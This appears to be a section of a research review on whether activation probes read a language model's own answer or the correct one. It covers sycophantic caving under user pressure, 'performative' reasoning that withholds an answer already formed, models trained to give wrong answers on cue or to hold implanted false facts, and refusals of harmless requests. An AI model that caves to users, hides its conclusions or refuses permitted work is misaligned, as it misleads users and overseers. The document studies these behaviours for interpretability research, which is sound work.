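*Why2Speak* found little sign that Qwen3-8B decides before it reasons. The model read part of a group conversation and chose whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe predicted its choice with an AUC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a text-only baseline. The standard deviations were 0.034 and 0.053, so the difference may well be noise. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

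The researchers also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the end of its prompt had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the baseline. This model writes its decision as the very next token, so its activations there should encode the decision. The method can therefore detect a decision that is present, which makes the reasoning model's low score less likely to be a failure of the method. A similar check would help interpret Cox and colleagues' low AUCs on Logical Deduction.

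The fine-tuned model spoke in 27.6% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and stayed silent in 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken. About 13% of moments in the full data call for speaking, so these rates imply that the model was about 75% accurate and that the limit for a truth reader is 0.875. If the model was similarly accurate on the prompts used for probing, 0.997 is well above that limit.

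*Why2Speak* also shows how combining data from different sources can create a false early signal. The examples that called for speaking came from constructed scenarios, while many of the others came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could predict the decision by recognising the source, as it could in Esakkiraja and colleagues' second benchmark. The researchers therefore repeated the test within groups of examples that called for the same type of contribution, such as correcting a fact, and the early signal fell close to the text-only baseline. But on complete conversations the early signal stayed modestly above the baseline, so the result partly depends on the kind of prompt.

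The researchers also probed at several points in the reasoning. The AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until three-quarters of the way through and jumped only at the end. The model might be making its decision at that point, but the reasoning may also have stated its conclusion by then. The text-only baseline received only the conversation, so it doesn't show how much of the final score comes from the text of the reasoning.

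One experiment in *Why2Speak* is close to the test on wrong answers. The researchers compared two targets, the type of contribution the conversation called for and the type the model named in its reasoning. GPT-5 sorted the stated reasons into five categories. The researchers trained probes on examples where the two targets matched and tested the probes on the 82 to 89 examples per model where the targets differed. Two of the three models had been trained with reinforcement learning. One was rewarded for correct decisions, and the other was also rewarded for depending on its written reasoning.

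| Model | Probe position | Matches correct category | Matches stated category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before reasoning | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| Original | After reasoning | 20.2% | 40.4% |
| Rewarded for accuracy | Before reasoning | 20.2% | 51.2% |
| Rewarded for accuracy | After reasoning | 14.3% | 51.2% |
| Also rewarded for dependence | Before reasoning | 36.6% | 29.3% |
| Also rewarded for dependence | After reasoning | 19.5% | 39.0% |

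For the first and third models, the probe's predictions showed no clear preference before the reasoning and favoured the stated category afterwards, when the reasoning already contained it. The researchers conclude that the models construct their stated reasons as they write. The second model fits this account less well, because its probe matched the stated category equally often before and after. Neither of its differences was statistically significant, perhaps because a probe can match often by favouring a common category. The categories are also unreliable, since two people who labelled 120 stated reasons agreed on only 38.3%.

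### Reading answers as the reasoning unfolds

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes throughout the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. Their attention probes take an average of the activations so far, with learned weights for the tokens. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the best probe predicted the model's final choice correctly 88.0% of the time, averaged over the reasoning. A linear probe on single tokens reached only 31.9%.

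Boppana and colleagues compared the probes with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. They also had a second language model read the unfinished reasoning and predict the first model's answer. On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the second model could do so only later. They call this performative reasoning, because the model continues to reason without revealing an answer it already has. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, predictions from all three methods improved more gradually and at similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

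A probe that reads the correct answer could produce the same gap on questions that DeepSeek-R1 usually gets right. The researchers told the second model not to solve the questions itself, so its results don't show how well the answer could be predicted by solving them. They also found that probes predicted answers earlier for larger models, but such a probe might do this too, because larger models know more of the correct answers. Forced answering provides stronger evidence because the model itself gives the answers.

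Boppana and colleagues also examined cases where the probe and the forced answer differed. They appear to have counted a prediction as right if it matched the model's eventual answer. Early in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux, the forced answer was right more often than the probe, but this advantage shrank as the reasoning continued. For GPT-OSS-120B on the same questions, the probe was right more often. On GPQA-Diamond, the forced answer did better for both models, perhaps because the researchers had trained the probes on MMLU-Redux. These cases show which method better predicts the model's eventual answer, but not whether either predicts the correct one. Testing that would require separate scores for questions the model finally got wrong, which the study doesn't report.

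Two results give partial evidence about which answer the probe reads. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 reached 90%, then its prediction switched when the model noted the difference between the versions in its reasoning. The probe was not simply reading the correct answer, which hadn't changed, although it might have been predicting the best answer based on the text so far. In one test with GPT-OSS-120B, the probe's predictions were correct more often than the model's final answers. The probe must have predicted the correct answer to some questions that the model got wrong, even though the researchers had trained it on the model's answers.

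*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) defines the early answer by the model's output probabilities at the end of each reasoning step. It reports that the model often moves to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. The paper's attention probes predict which stage the model has reached rather than which answer it will give. Knowing the correct answer isn't enough to tell the stage, though a probe might partly infer the stage from how easy the question seems.

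In *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a LessWrong post, a researcher trained linear probes on 500 two-option questions that Gemma-3 27B answered after reasoning for an average of 260 tokens. The probes were close to chance until the last 40 tokens and matched the model's own accuracy only in the last ten. The researcher concluded that the model mainly works out its answer at the very end. But in *Reasoning Theater*, a linear probe also failed where an attention probe succeeded, so Gemma's answer may have been present earlier in a form that a probe can't read from a single token's activations.

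The high scores at the end are ambiguous for a different reason. The researcher trained the probes on the correct answers, and their accuracy levelled off near the model's, which was 86%. A probe that perfectly read the model's own answer would score 86%, but so would a probe that read the correct answer with some errors and was right 86% of the time, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. The first probe would agree with the model on every question, and the second on about 76%. On the 70 or so questions the model got wrong, the first would never give the correct answer, and the second would give it about 60 times.

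## Wrong answers induced by a user's suggestion, a planted error or fine-tuning

A model makes few mistakes on easy questions, and when it gets a hard one wrong, its activations may not contain the correct answer. Researchers can avoid both problems by having a user suggest a wrong answer, inserting a false step into the model's working, or training the model to answer incorrectly. These methods can produce hundreds of errors on questions the model otherwise gets right. They also let researchers compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so the errors don't have to come from harder questions.

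Suggestions induce wrong answers through sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer to agree with the user. Researchers therefore need to check first that the model could have answered correctly. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, asked the model each question ten times without a suggestion and kept the questions it got right more than half the time. But a model that is right six times out of ten would often be wrong without any pressure, so this check doesn't guarantee that the suggestion caused an error. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a stricter control and replays the same conversation without the line that applies the pressure. If a model changes its answer in 30% of conversations with that line and 10% without it, the pressure accounts for about 20 percentage points.

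### Three candidate answers

A user's suggestion complicates the test because a probe might read the suggestion rather than the model's answer or the correct one. Suppose a user asks which planet is closest to the Sun and says they think it's Venus, and the model answers Venus instead of Mercury. A probe that predicts "Venus" may be reading either the model's answer or the suggestion in the prompt. Four kinds of case help to show which one the probe reads.

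| Case | User suggests | Model answers | What the case separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caved | Venus | Venus | The model's answer from the correct one |
| Resisted | Venus | Mercury | The model's answer from the suggestion |
| Wrong in another way | Venus | Mars | The model's answer from both |
| User right | Mercury | Mercury | Agreeing with the user from caving |

Suppose a model correctly answers 1,000 four-option questions when nobody suggests an answer. A user then suggests a wrong option on 800 questions and the correct option on the other 200. The next table shows how often three imaginary probes, each reading one candidate perfectly, would match the model's answer.

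| Case | Questions | Reads correct answer | Reads suggestion | Reads model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caved | 240 | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Resisted | 520 | 520 | 0 | 520 |
| Wrong in another way | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| User right | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 440 | 1,000 |

When the model adopts the user's wrong suggestion, a probe that reads the suggestion gives the same output as one that reads the model's answer. Adding cases where the model resists the suggestion distinguishes the two, because the suggestion never matches the model's answer in those cases. However, a probe could match the model's answer in both groups without reading it if it picked up the correct answer, the suggestion and how insistent the user was, since insistence may determine whether the model gives in.

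When a probe matches the model's output in the 40 cases where the model gives a wrong answer other than the suggested one, the match is harder to explain this way, because the output is neither the correct answer nor the suggestion. These cases are also rare, which makes the match rate imprecise. If a probe matched the output in 30 of the 40, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 86%. Yes/no questions have no such cases, because the only wrong answer is the one the user suggested. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), a study of whether models admit to using hints, counts these answers separately from those that follow the hint.

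Cases where the user is right matter most for probes that predict whether the model has caved. A probe that detects only agreement would perfectly separate the 240 caved cases from the 520 resisted ones. But it would also flag the 200 cases where the model agreed with a correct suggestion, so only 55% of its warnings would be right. When the model rejects a correct suggestion, its answer differs from both the suggestion and the correct answer, so the case can distinguish a probe that reads the model's answer from one that reads either of the others.

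Models may also follow correct suggestions without knowing the answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a correct hint raised accuracy from 29% to 46% for one model and from 13% to 34% for another. The cases where the user is right should therefore also come from questions the model can answer without help.

### Agreeing with true and false claims

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. For example, a user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5, or 6. They used arithmetic and simple factual statements, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. They built a difference-of-means probe for each kind of agreement. Cox and colleagues used the same probe design for early answers.

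In Qwen3-30B, the probes at layers 5 to 15 separated the two kinds of agreement only moderately, with AUCs of about 0.6 to 0.8. They mostly distinguished agreement from disagreement. Between layers 20 and 30, the AUC exceeded 0.97. A researcher who probed only an early layer and left out the cases where the user was right could have mistaken an agreement probe for a sycophancy probe.

The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the claim is true, so a probe that detects false statements would also separate them. The steering results make this explanation less likely. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims by 16.6 points, averaged over layers, and changed no other measured behaviour by more than about one point. A direction that pushed the model towards false statements in general should also have made it reject true claims.

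Without steering, the model almost never agreed with a false claim in this data set. The sycophantic replies used to build the probe were therefore probably supplied to the model rather than generated by it. If so, the probe shows how the model represents a sycophantic reply, not how it represents a decision to give one. Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where half of its unsteered answers agreed with misinformation from the user. Steering along the sycophancy direction again mainly affected sycophantic agreement, but less selectively.

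### Following the model's leaning during its reasoning

Duszenko studied four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, the user talked about a personal worry, then asked a four-option science question and suggested a wrong answer. One user, worried because a tsunami had hit their grandmother's village, asked which events are most common at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes.

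After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko measured the probability of every option and calculated the log-odds of the correct answer against the suggested one:

log [P(correct answer) / P(suggested answer)]

A positive value means the model favours the correct answer. In the tsunami conversation, the value fell from +5.4 to −2.4 during one sentence in which the model mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's answer. A small neural network that predicted these values from the activations explained 48% to 74% of their variance, depending on the model. A linear predictor explained 14% to 46%.

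This target has an advantage over a simple label for whether the model caved, because the correct answer and the suggestion stay the same throughout a conversation. A probe that read only those two could not predict how the model's leaning changes from one sentence to the next. But some of the explained variance may come from differences between conversations, and the probe may be tracking the reasoning text, which changes along with the leaning.

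Duszenko did compare probes with a text-only baseline on a related task, recognising sentences that push the model towards a wrong answer. To find these sentences, Duszenko let the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before a sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct answers by a set amount. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, with that amount set at 20 points.

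| Model | Probe | Word-count baseline |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The Llama probe clearly used more than word counts. For Falcon, the words alone predicted better than the activations, so its probe provides no evidence of an internal signal. Duszenko suggests that the signal may be in components the probe didn't read, since part of Falcon's architecture differs from the other models'.

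The labels also combine two of the four cases, because a judge model decided only whether each final answer was correct. A wrong answer therefore counted as sycophantic even if it differed from the user's suggestion. The user's suggestion was never correct, so the anchors don't show whether a probe would also respond to sentences that agree with a correct one.

The probes' accuracy ranged from 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and rose to between 73% and 78% at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning instead of being fixed by the prompt. That fits the results, but 68% for the smallest model is well above chance, so the prompt seems to affect how likely a model is to cave. The models also sampled their responses, which limits how well any probe could predict the outcome before the reasoning began.

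### Pushback that names no answer

A user can pressure a model without suggesting an answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), the user responded to the model's first answer with a phrase such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" With open-ended questions, this leaves no suggested answer for a probe to pick up. But on a yes/no question, doubting one answer implies the other.

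Gemma-3-4B answered the 817 TruthfulQA questions and then received this pushback. It kept a correct answer on 31% of the questions and abandoned a correct answer on 21%. The best linear probe separated these two groups with 99.6% accuracy.

That score may be weak evidence about the model's decision, because the training examples include the model's second reply. In the paper's example, the reply in which the model gives in begins by praising the user's challenge and apologising, while the reply in which it keeps its answer includes "I understand your doubt." A probe that reads the activations after those words could succeed by detecting an apology. The main results don't include a text-only baseline, and the probes were already accurate in early layers, as one would expect if the wording revealed much of the label.

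On another 11% of questions, or about 90, the model changed a wrong answer to a correct one. The user's doubt was justified here, so these are the counterpart of the user-right cases. Testing the existing probes on these questions would be an easy way to tell whether they detect the model backing down or the loss of a correct answer. They should flag these questions only if they detect backing down.

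The most accurate probe did not give the most useful direction for steering. That probe, at 99.6%, read the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. Steering along a residual-stream direction left Gemma's rate of abandoning correct answers almost unchanged, at 41.2% compared with 40.7%. Steering selected attention heads, which carry information between token positions, lowered the rate to 34.4%. Steering selected heads in Llama-3.2-3B lowered its rate from 51.7% to 25.0%.

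Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a truthfulness direction from earlier research. This made both the first and second answers more accurate but did not reduce the rate of caving. In individual attention heads, the truthfulness and caving directions pointed slightly away from each other on average. The caving probes therefore seem to detect something other than the correct answer, although they could still be detecting an apology.

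### Caving on opinions

Questions of opinion have no correct answer, so they offer another way to test whether a probe depends on one. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in to a user on facts with giving in on opinions. GPT-5-mini wrote the start of each conversation, in which the assistant either corrected a user's false claim or stayed neutral about the user's opinion, and the user then pushed back. The model under study wrote only the next reply. The researchers trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on both.

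| Training → test | AUC, Gemma-3-12B | AUC, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A probe trained on opinions can't have learned to detect the correct answer. Gemma's opinion probe still reached 0.87 on facts, so most of the signal it uses there is not about correctness. Llama's lower scores are harder to interpret because its fact probe might rely on whether the reply is true or on wording common in replies about facts.

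Both kinds of probe read the activations after the reply, which GPT-5-mini had shortened to the part that best showed whether the model caved. The reply therefore already reveals the label. The user's factual claims were also always false, so agreeing and being wrong always went together. These results show how similar the two kinds of caving are, as measured by probes after the reply, but not whether a probe could predict either kind beforehand.

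Removing obvious cues from the prompt helps, but it may leave others. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used prompts with personality descriptions to produce several kinds of sycophancy. New probes could tell the kinds apart almost perfectly without those descriptions, but the remaining scenarios were meant to produce different kinds of sycophancy, so their wording may still have revealed which kind to expect.

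### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

When challenged, a model sometimes changes its final answer even though its reasoning still reaches the original one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged them over eight more rounds, using doubt, emotional appeals, supposed expert opinion and wrong suggestions. In each round, they recorded both the answer the model's reasoning reached and the answer the model gave.

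When Qwen3-32B first changed a correct answer to a wrong one, its reasoning still reached the correct answer in 50.7% of 67 cases on general-knowledge questions and 50.0% of 40 cases on MMLU-Pro, a harder set with up to ten options. With the model's separate reasoning turned off, these rates fell to 12.8% and 14.6%. A language model judged what the reasoning concluded. To check its judgments, the researchers gave GPT-4o 100 cases judged to have correct reasoning and a wrong answer. GPT-4o found the same conclusion in 86 and no clear conclusion in 13.

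In these cases, a probe might also read the conclusion of the model's reasoning. That conclusion is in the text once the reasoning ends, so a probe that predicts the correct answer after that point may be reading what the model has just written rather than knowledge the model did not express. A researcher can check this by scoring the probe separately on cases where the model caved and its reasoning also reached a wrong answer.

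Li and colleagues measured the model's output probabilities instead of probing its activations. In 84% of the cases where the reasoning was correct but the final answer was wrong, the correct option was the most probable one immediately before the answer, and its average probability was 0.82. They argue that something then overrides the correct option. But when answers are sampled, an option with a probability of 0.82 is still not chosen 18% of the time. Because the researchers selected cases where the final answer was wrong, some of these errors may be due to chance in sampling.

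In these cases, a probe that predicts the correct option would count as following the truth if the researcher scores it against the answer the model gave. If the researcher instead scores it against the model's most probable answer, the probe would count as following the model's output 84% of the time.

### Errors planted in the model's working

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, put wrong answers into what looked like the model's own earlier work, rather than having a user suggest them. They used arithmetic problems with two to four steps and changed the result of an earlier step before asking the model to continue. The new value might be too large by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit.

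The researchers trained a linear probe to tell prompts with an error planted in an earlier step from prompts without one. Its AUC exceeded 0.98 for all five models, counting Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning as two. They then tested whether the probe's score predicted failure, meaning a wrong final answer to a problem that the model solved without the planted error. The AUC for predicting failure was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

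Every problem in the test behind the second result had a planted error, so a perfect error detector would have given them all the same high score and could not have ranked them by outcome. The activations may still have contained some sign of the coming failure, but finding out would require a probe trained on failures.

There were also few failures to predict. The instruction-tuned models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error. Each condition apparently had 86 problems, so at most about 27 could count as failures for any of these models. The AUC would then have a standard error of about 0.07 or more, large enough to miss a weak relationship in a single model. A strong relationship is unlikely, given five results so close to 0.5.

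Some of the probes' success at detecting errors came from the text of the prompt. At layer 0, where activations reflect which tokens are present but the model has not yet combined them, a probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt already reached an AUC of about 0.91. But the probes at later layers also detected kinds of error absent from their training data. Even for values off by one, which look plausible, the AUC was at least 0.916. This suggests that the probes detected an inconsistency between the problem and the earlier result, of the kind that redoing the calculation would reveal.

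In another experiment, the models recalculated the earlier step whenever the probe detected an error. The probe then flagged far fewer errors, but the final answers were hardly more accurate. The models failed most of the problems anyway, so the planted error was often not the reason for a wrong answer.

### Models trained to make mistakes on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. A model answering as Bob said a sum was right only if the first digit was one too high. When asked whether one sentence contradicted another, it based its answer on words such as "not" or "never". They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, using eight base models and 12 tasks.

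The probes were fitted on Alice prompts, where the model's answer was also the correct one, and tested on Bob prompts. As in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, the training data could not determine whether a probe would follow the model's answer or the correct one. On questions where Alice and Bob disagreed, probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's answer.

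Truth-following was the aim here, because the researchers wanted probes that could report what a model knows when its answers are unreliable. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe closed:

share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three AUCs measure how well a probe ranks correct answers. The ceiling comes from a probe for the truth on Alice prompts, and the floor from a probe for Bob's answers on Bob prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The same probe would fail as a predictor of what the model would say to Bob.

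The choice of layer matters for the same reason. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where a probe worked nearly as well on Alice prompts as at the best layer. Applying this rule requires no examples of wrong answers, and it tends to select layers where probes followed the truth. A researcher who wants to predict the model's output would have more reason to try later layers, but would still need to test them on Bob prompts.

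The design of the addition task may have made the truth easier for a probe to find. To give Bob's answer, a model must detect whether the first digit is one too high, which requires some information about the true sum. The name also comes after the sum in these prompts, so the model processes the sum before it reaches the name that determines whose answer to give.

The task with pairs of sentences has neither feature, because the name comes first and looking for negative words doesn't require working out whether the sentences contradict each other. Even so, a standard linear probe recovered 83% of the gap on hard questions, compared with 74% for additions. The models therefore seem to compute the correct answer even when Bob's answer doesn't depend on it. Training may not have removed this computation because Alice's answers still require it.

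### Models taught false facts

Training can also replace a fact with a false claim in every context, so that keeping the correct version serves no purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model used such claims when writing code or making estimates, and it often defended them when another model argued against them.

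The researchers then trained a probe on unrelated true and false statements and applied it to the new claims. In most cases, it classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Although the probe was trained with correct labels, it mostly followed what the model had been taught. This is desirable in a probe meant to read the model's beliefs, but it would be a serious problem for anyone using the probe to correct the model's mistakes.

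The probe could hardly have done anything else on the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, because the model had never learned what really happened.

The probe gave similar results when the researchers skipped the training and stated the claim in a persuasive system prompt. Unlike the trained models, models with these prompts often abandoned the claim when challenged. A truth probe can therefore classify a claim as true just because it is stated in the prompt, and a user's suggestion creates the same ambiguity. The change in the probe's output is not enough to show that the model has adopted a lasting belief.

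In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues taught 20 false facts and 20 true ones to Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not taught it. They trained a probe on 59 of these topics to separate true from false and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about plausible but false earlier events.

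Even when the probe succeeded, the model may not have doubted the claim. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected traces of that style. Teaching the model true facts in the same way partly controlled for this, because a probe that detected only the style would have classified those as false too.

### How induced errors differ from natural ones

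Researchers usually induce errors on questions that the model can answer, so its activations are more likely to encode the correct answer. Many natural errors occur on questions where the activations may not encode it, such as those that models never answered correctly in Gekhman and colleagues' tests of factual recall. A probe that finds the correct answer whenever a model adopts a user's wrong suggestion may find nothing when the model hasn't learned that answer.

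Sorting natural errors can make their comparison with induced errors fairer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) takes questions that a model gets wrong and checks whether any of five further samples contains a correct answer. Errors for which at least one sample does are more like induced errors. If a probe matches the correct answer on these errors but not on the others, results from induced errors probably apply to only some of the model's natural errors.

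Induced errors also have an unusually clear cause, such as the name Bob, a user's doubts or a wrong number in the working. A probe may detect that cause and work well in the experiment, then fail on natural errors where the cause is absent. Misleading cues affect natural errors too, but they vary more from question to question, so a probe is less likely to succeed by detecting a single cue.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations towards that subject. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced this bias, but also affected how far the model adopted the false facts it was taught. A probe that separates taught falsehoods from other statements might therefore be detecting traces of the training.

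*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that could help with this. A model is trained once to believe any claim placed in a marked part of the prompt, and on some tests this works nearly as well as training on each claim separately. Researchers could then compare the same model with and without a particular false belief, although the claim would again be in the prompt, where the probe could read it.

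The most direct check is to train a probe on induced errors and test it on the same model's natural errors. If the probe is supposed to read the model's answer, the training set should include both cases where the model adopted the user's suggestion and cases where it resisted, and the test questions should contain no suggestion. If the probe still matches the model's wrong answers, it can't have been relying on the user's suggestion.

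## Tool calls and refusals that do not fit the request

Models can also take the wrong action, such as using a calculator for a sum they can easily do or refusing a harmless request. To extend the test to actions, researchers replace the correct answer with the action the model should take, and the model's answer with the action it takes. The disagreement set consists of unnecessary and missing tool calls, or of harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones it answers.

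### When a model needs a tool

Whether a model needs a calculator depends on how well it calculates, so no single answer key for tool calls fits every model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues defined need separately for each model. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, and the researchers counted a tool as needed if at least one answer was wrong. They then offered the model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 TruthfulQA questions, and recorded whether it called the tool.

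| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arithmetic* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 67.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 51.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 32.9% | 54.0% |
| *TruthfulQA* | | | | | |
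| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 60.5% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 18.7% | 23.1% | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 57.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.1% | 20.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 32.8% |

On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly called the calculator too often, while the other three models mostly called it too rarely. Llama-3.2-3B used it on 25% of the problems where it needed help and 31% of those where it didn't. Across the eight rows, the correlation between needing a tool and calling one ranges from −0.07 to 0.23, so these data are well suited to testing which of the two a probe reads.

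The definition of need is strict, though, because a single mistake in ten attempts means that a problem counts as needing a tool. A model that gets a problem right 98% of the time has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in ten attempts. If it then answers without a tool, the study counts a mismatch. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7%. Some of the missing calls are therefore reasonable, since the model usually gets those problems right without a tool.

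### Recognition and action

Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. Need probes predicted whether the model needed the tool, and action probes predicted whether the model called it. They scored the probes by the correlation between predicted and actual labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The action probes scored above 0.4 at most positions on both data sets. For most models, the need probes also scored above 0.4 across many middle and late layers on arithmetic, but at far fewer positions on TruthfulQA. Steering along the action probe's direction corrected 66% to 100% of the mismatched calls, so that direction influences the model's behavior.

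The researchers then divided each decision into two stages. The model first recognises whether it needs a tool, then acts on that recognition. They treated the need probe's output at the last token and last layer as the model's recognition. Suppose a model calls the calculator for 21 + 59, which it always gets right on its own. If the probe predicts "not needed", the researchers conclude that the model recognised this but failed to act on it. If the probe predicts "needed", they attribute the mistake to recognition. In both models they traced this way, most mismatches occurred in the second stage, which they call a knowing-doing gap.

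That result follows almost automatically from having an accurate probe. Need and action each have two values, so when they differ, the probe must match one or the other. Therefore:

share of mismatches placed in the second stage = the need probe's accuracy on the mismatches

If a probe correctly identifies whether a tool is needed in 90% of the mismatches, the study will attribute 90% of them to a gap between what the model recognised and what it did. A program that only counted the digits in each problem would give the same result if it were equally accurate, even though it has no access to the model. This percentage therefore shows that the probe follows need when need and action differ, but not that the model recognised the need.

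Surface difficulty is a plausible explanation on arithmetic. The problems came from 13 families, ranging from one-step sums to products of three-digit numbers and chains of up to 39 terms. A probe could predict need fairly well by recognising the family or the length of the expression. Cheng and colleagues suggest that need is easier to read on arithmetic because difficulty is visible in the expression. They also found many mismatches where the need probe was very confident, so the gap is less likely to come from borderline cases, but a probe that had learned to recognise long multiplications would also be confident.

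The study's data could support a stronger test. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator on 2,085 problems and Qwen3-8B on only 578, so at least 1,507 problems required it for Llama but not for Qwen. On most of these, a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations should predict "not needed" if it reads that model's own limits, whereas it should often predict "needed" if it detects only general difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues used the same kind of comparison between models for correctness probes.

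### Letting the probe decide

Cheng and colleagues also used the need probe to control the models. They forced the model to begin a tool call when the probe predicted that a tool was needed, and blocked the call otherwise. The action always matched the probe's prediction, so the remaining mismatch rate is the probe's error rate. The last column below, calculated from the full data, shows what the mismatch rate would be if the model never called a tool.

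| Model and questions | Model decides | Probe decides | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

Removing the calculator would have produced most of the improvement for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, but it would have made results slightly worse for Llama-3.1-8B, so the Llama probe supplied useful information. The study reports only how well tool calls matched the need for them, not whether the final answers became more accurate.

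These error rates also imply that the two-stage result depends little on the model's behaviour. If the probes were as accurate on mismatches as on other questions, they would place 80% to 91% of the mismatches in the second stage.

Asking the models directly leads to a different conclusion. Cheng and colleagues had each model say, before answering, whether it needed a tool. The replies were a poor guide to actual need, with correlations of at most 0.23, but Qwen3-8B acted against its own reply on only 2% of arithmetic problems. By this measure, the model follows its own judgement of whether it needs a tool, but that judgement is poor. The researchers object that a model tends to stay consistent with what it has just written, and that the extra question changed between 18% and 49% of the models' tool decisions. The objection is fair, but it leaves the study without an independent measure of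 what the models recognise during the ordinary task.

### Whether agents already know

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim from a wider range of tasks. Its benchmark has easy, medium and hard versions of each task, with questions such as the capital of France or the year of an invented treaty. The paper counts a tool as needed if the model failed its only attempt without one. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted this need with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models.

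The probes were probably not just reading the models' decisions. By default, the models averaged about one to two tool calls per task and made many calls even on easy tasks, so their calls would have been a poor predictor of whether a task needed a tool.

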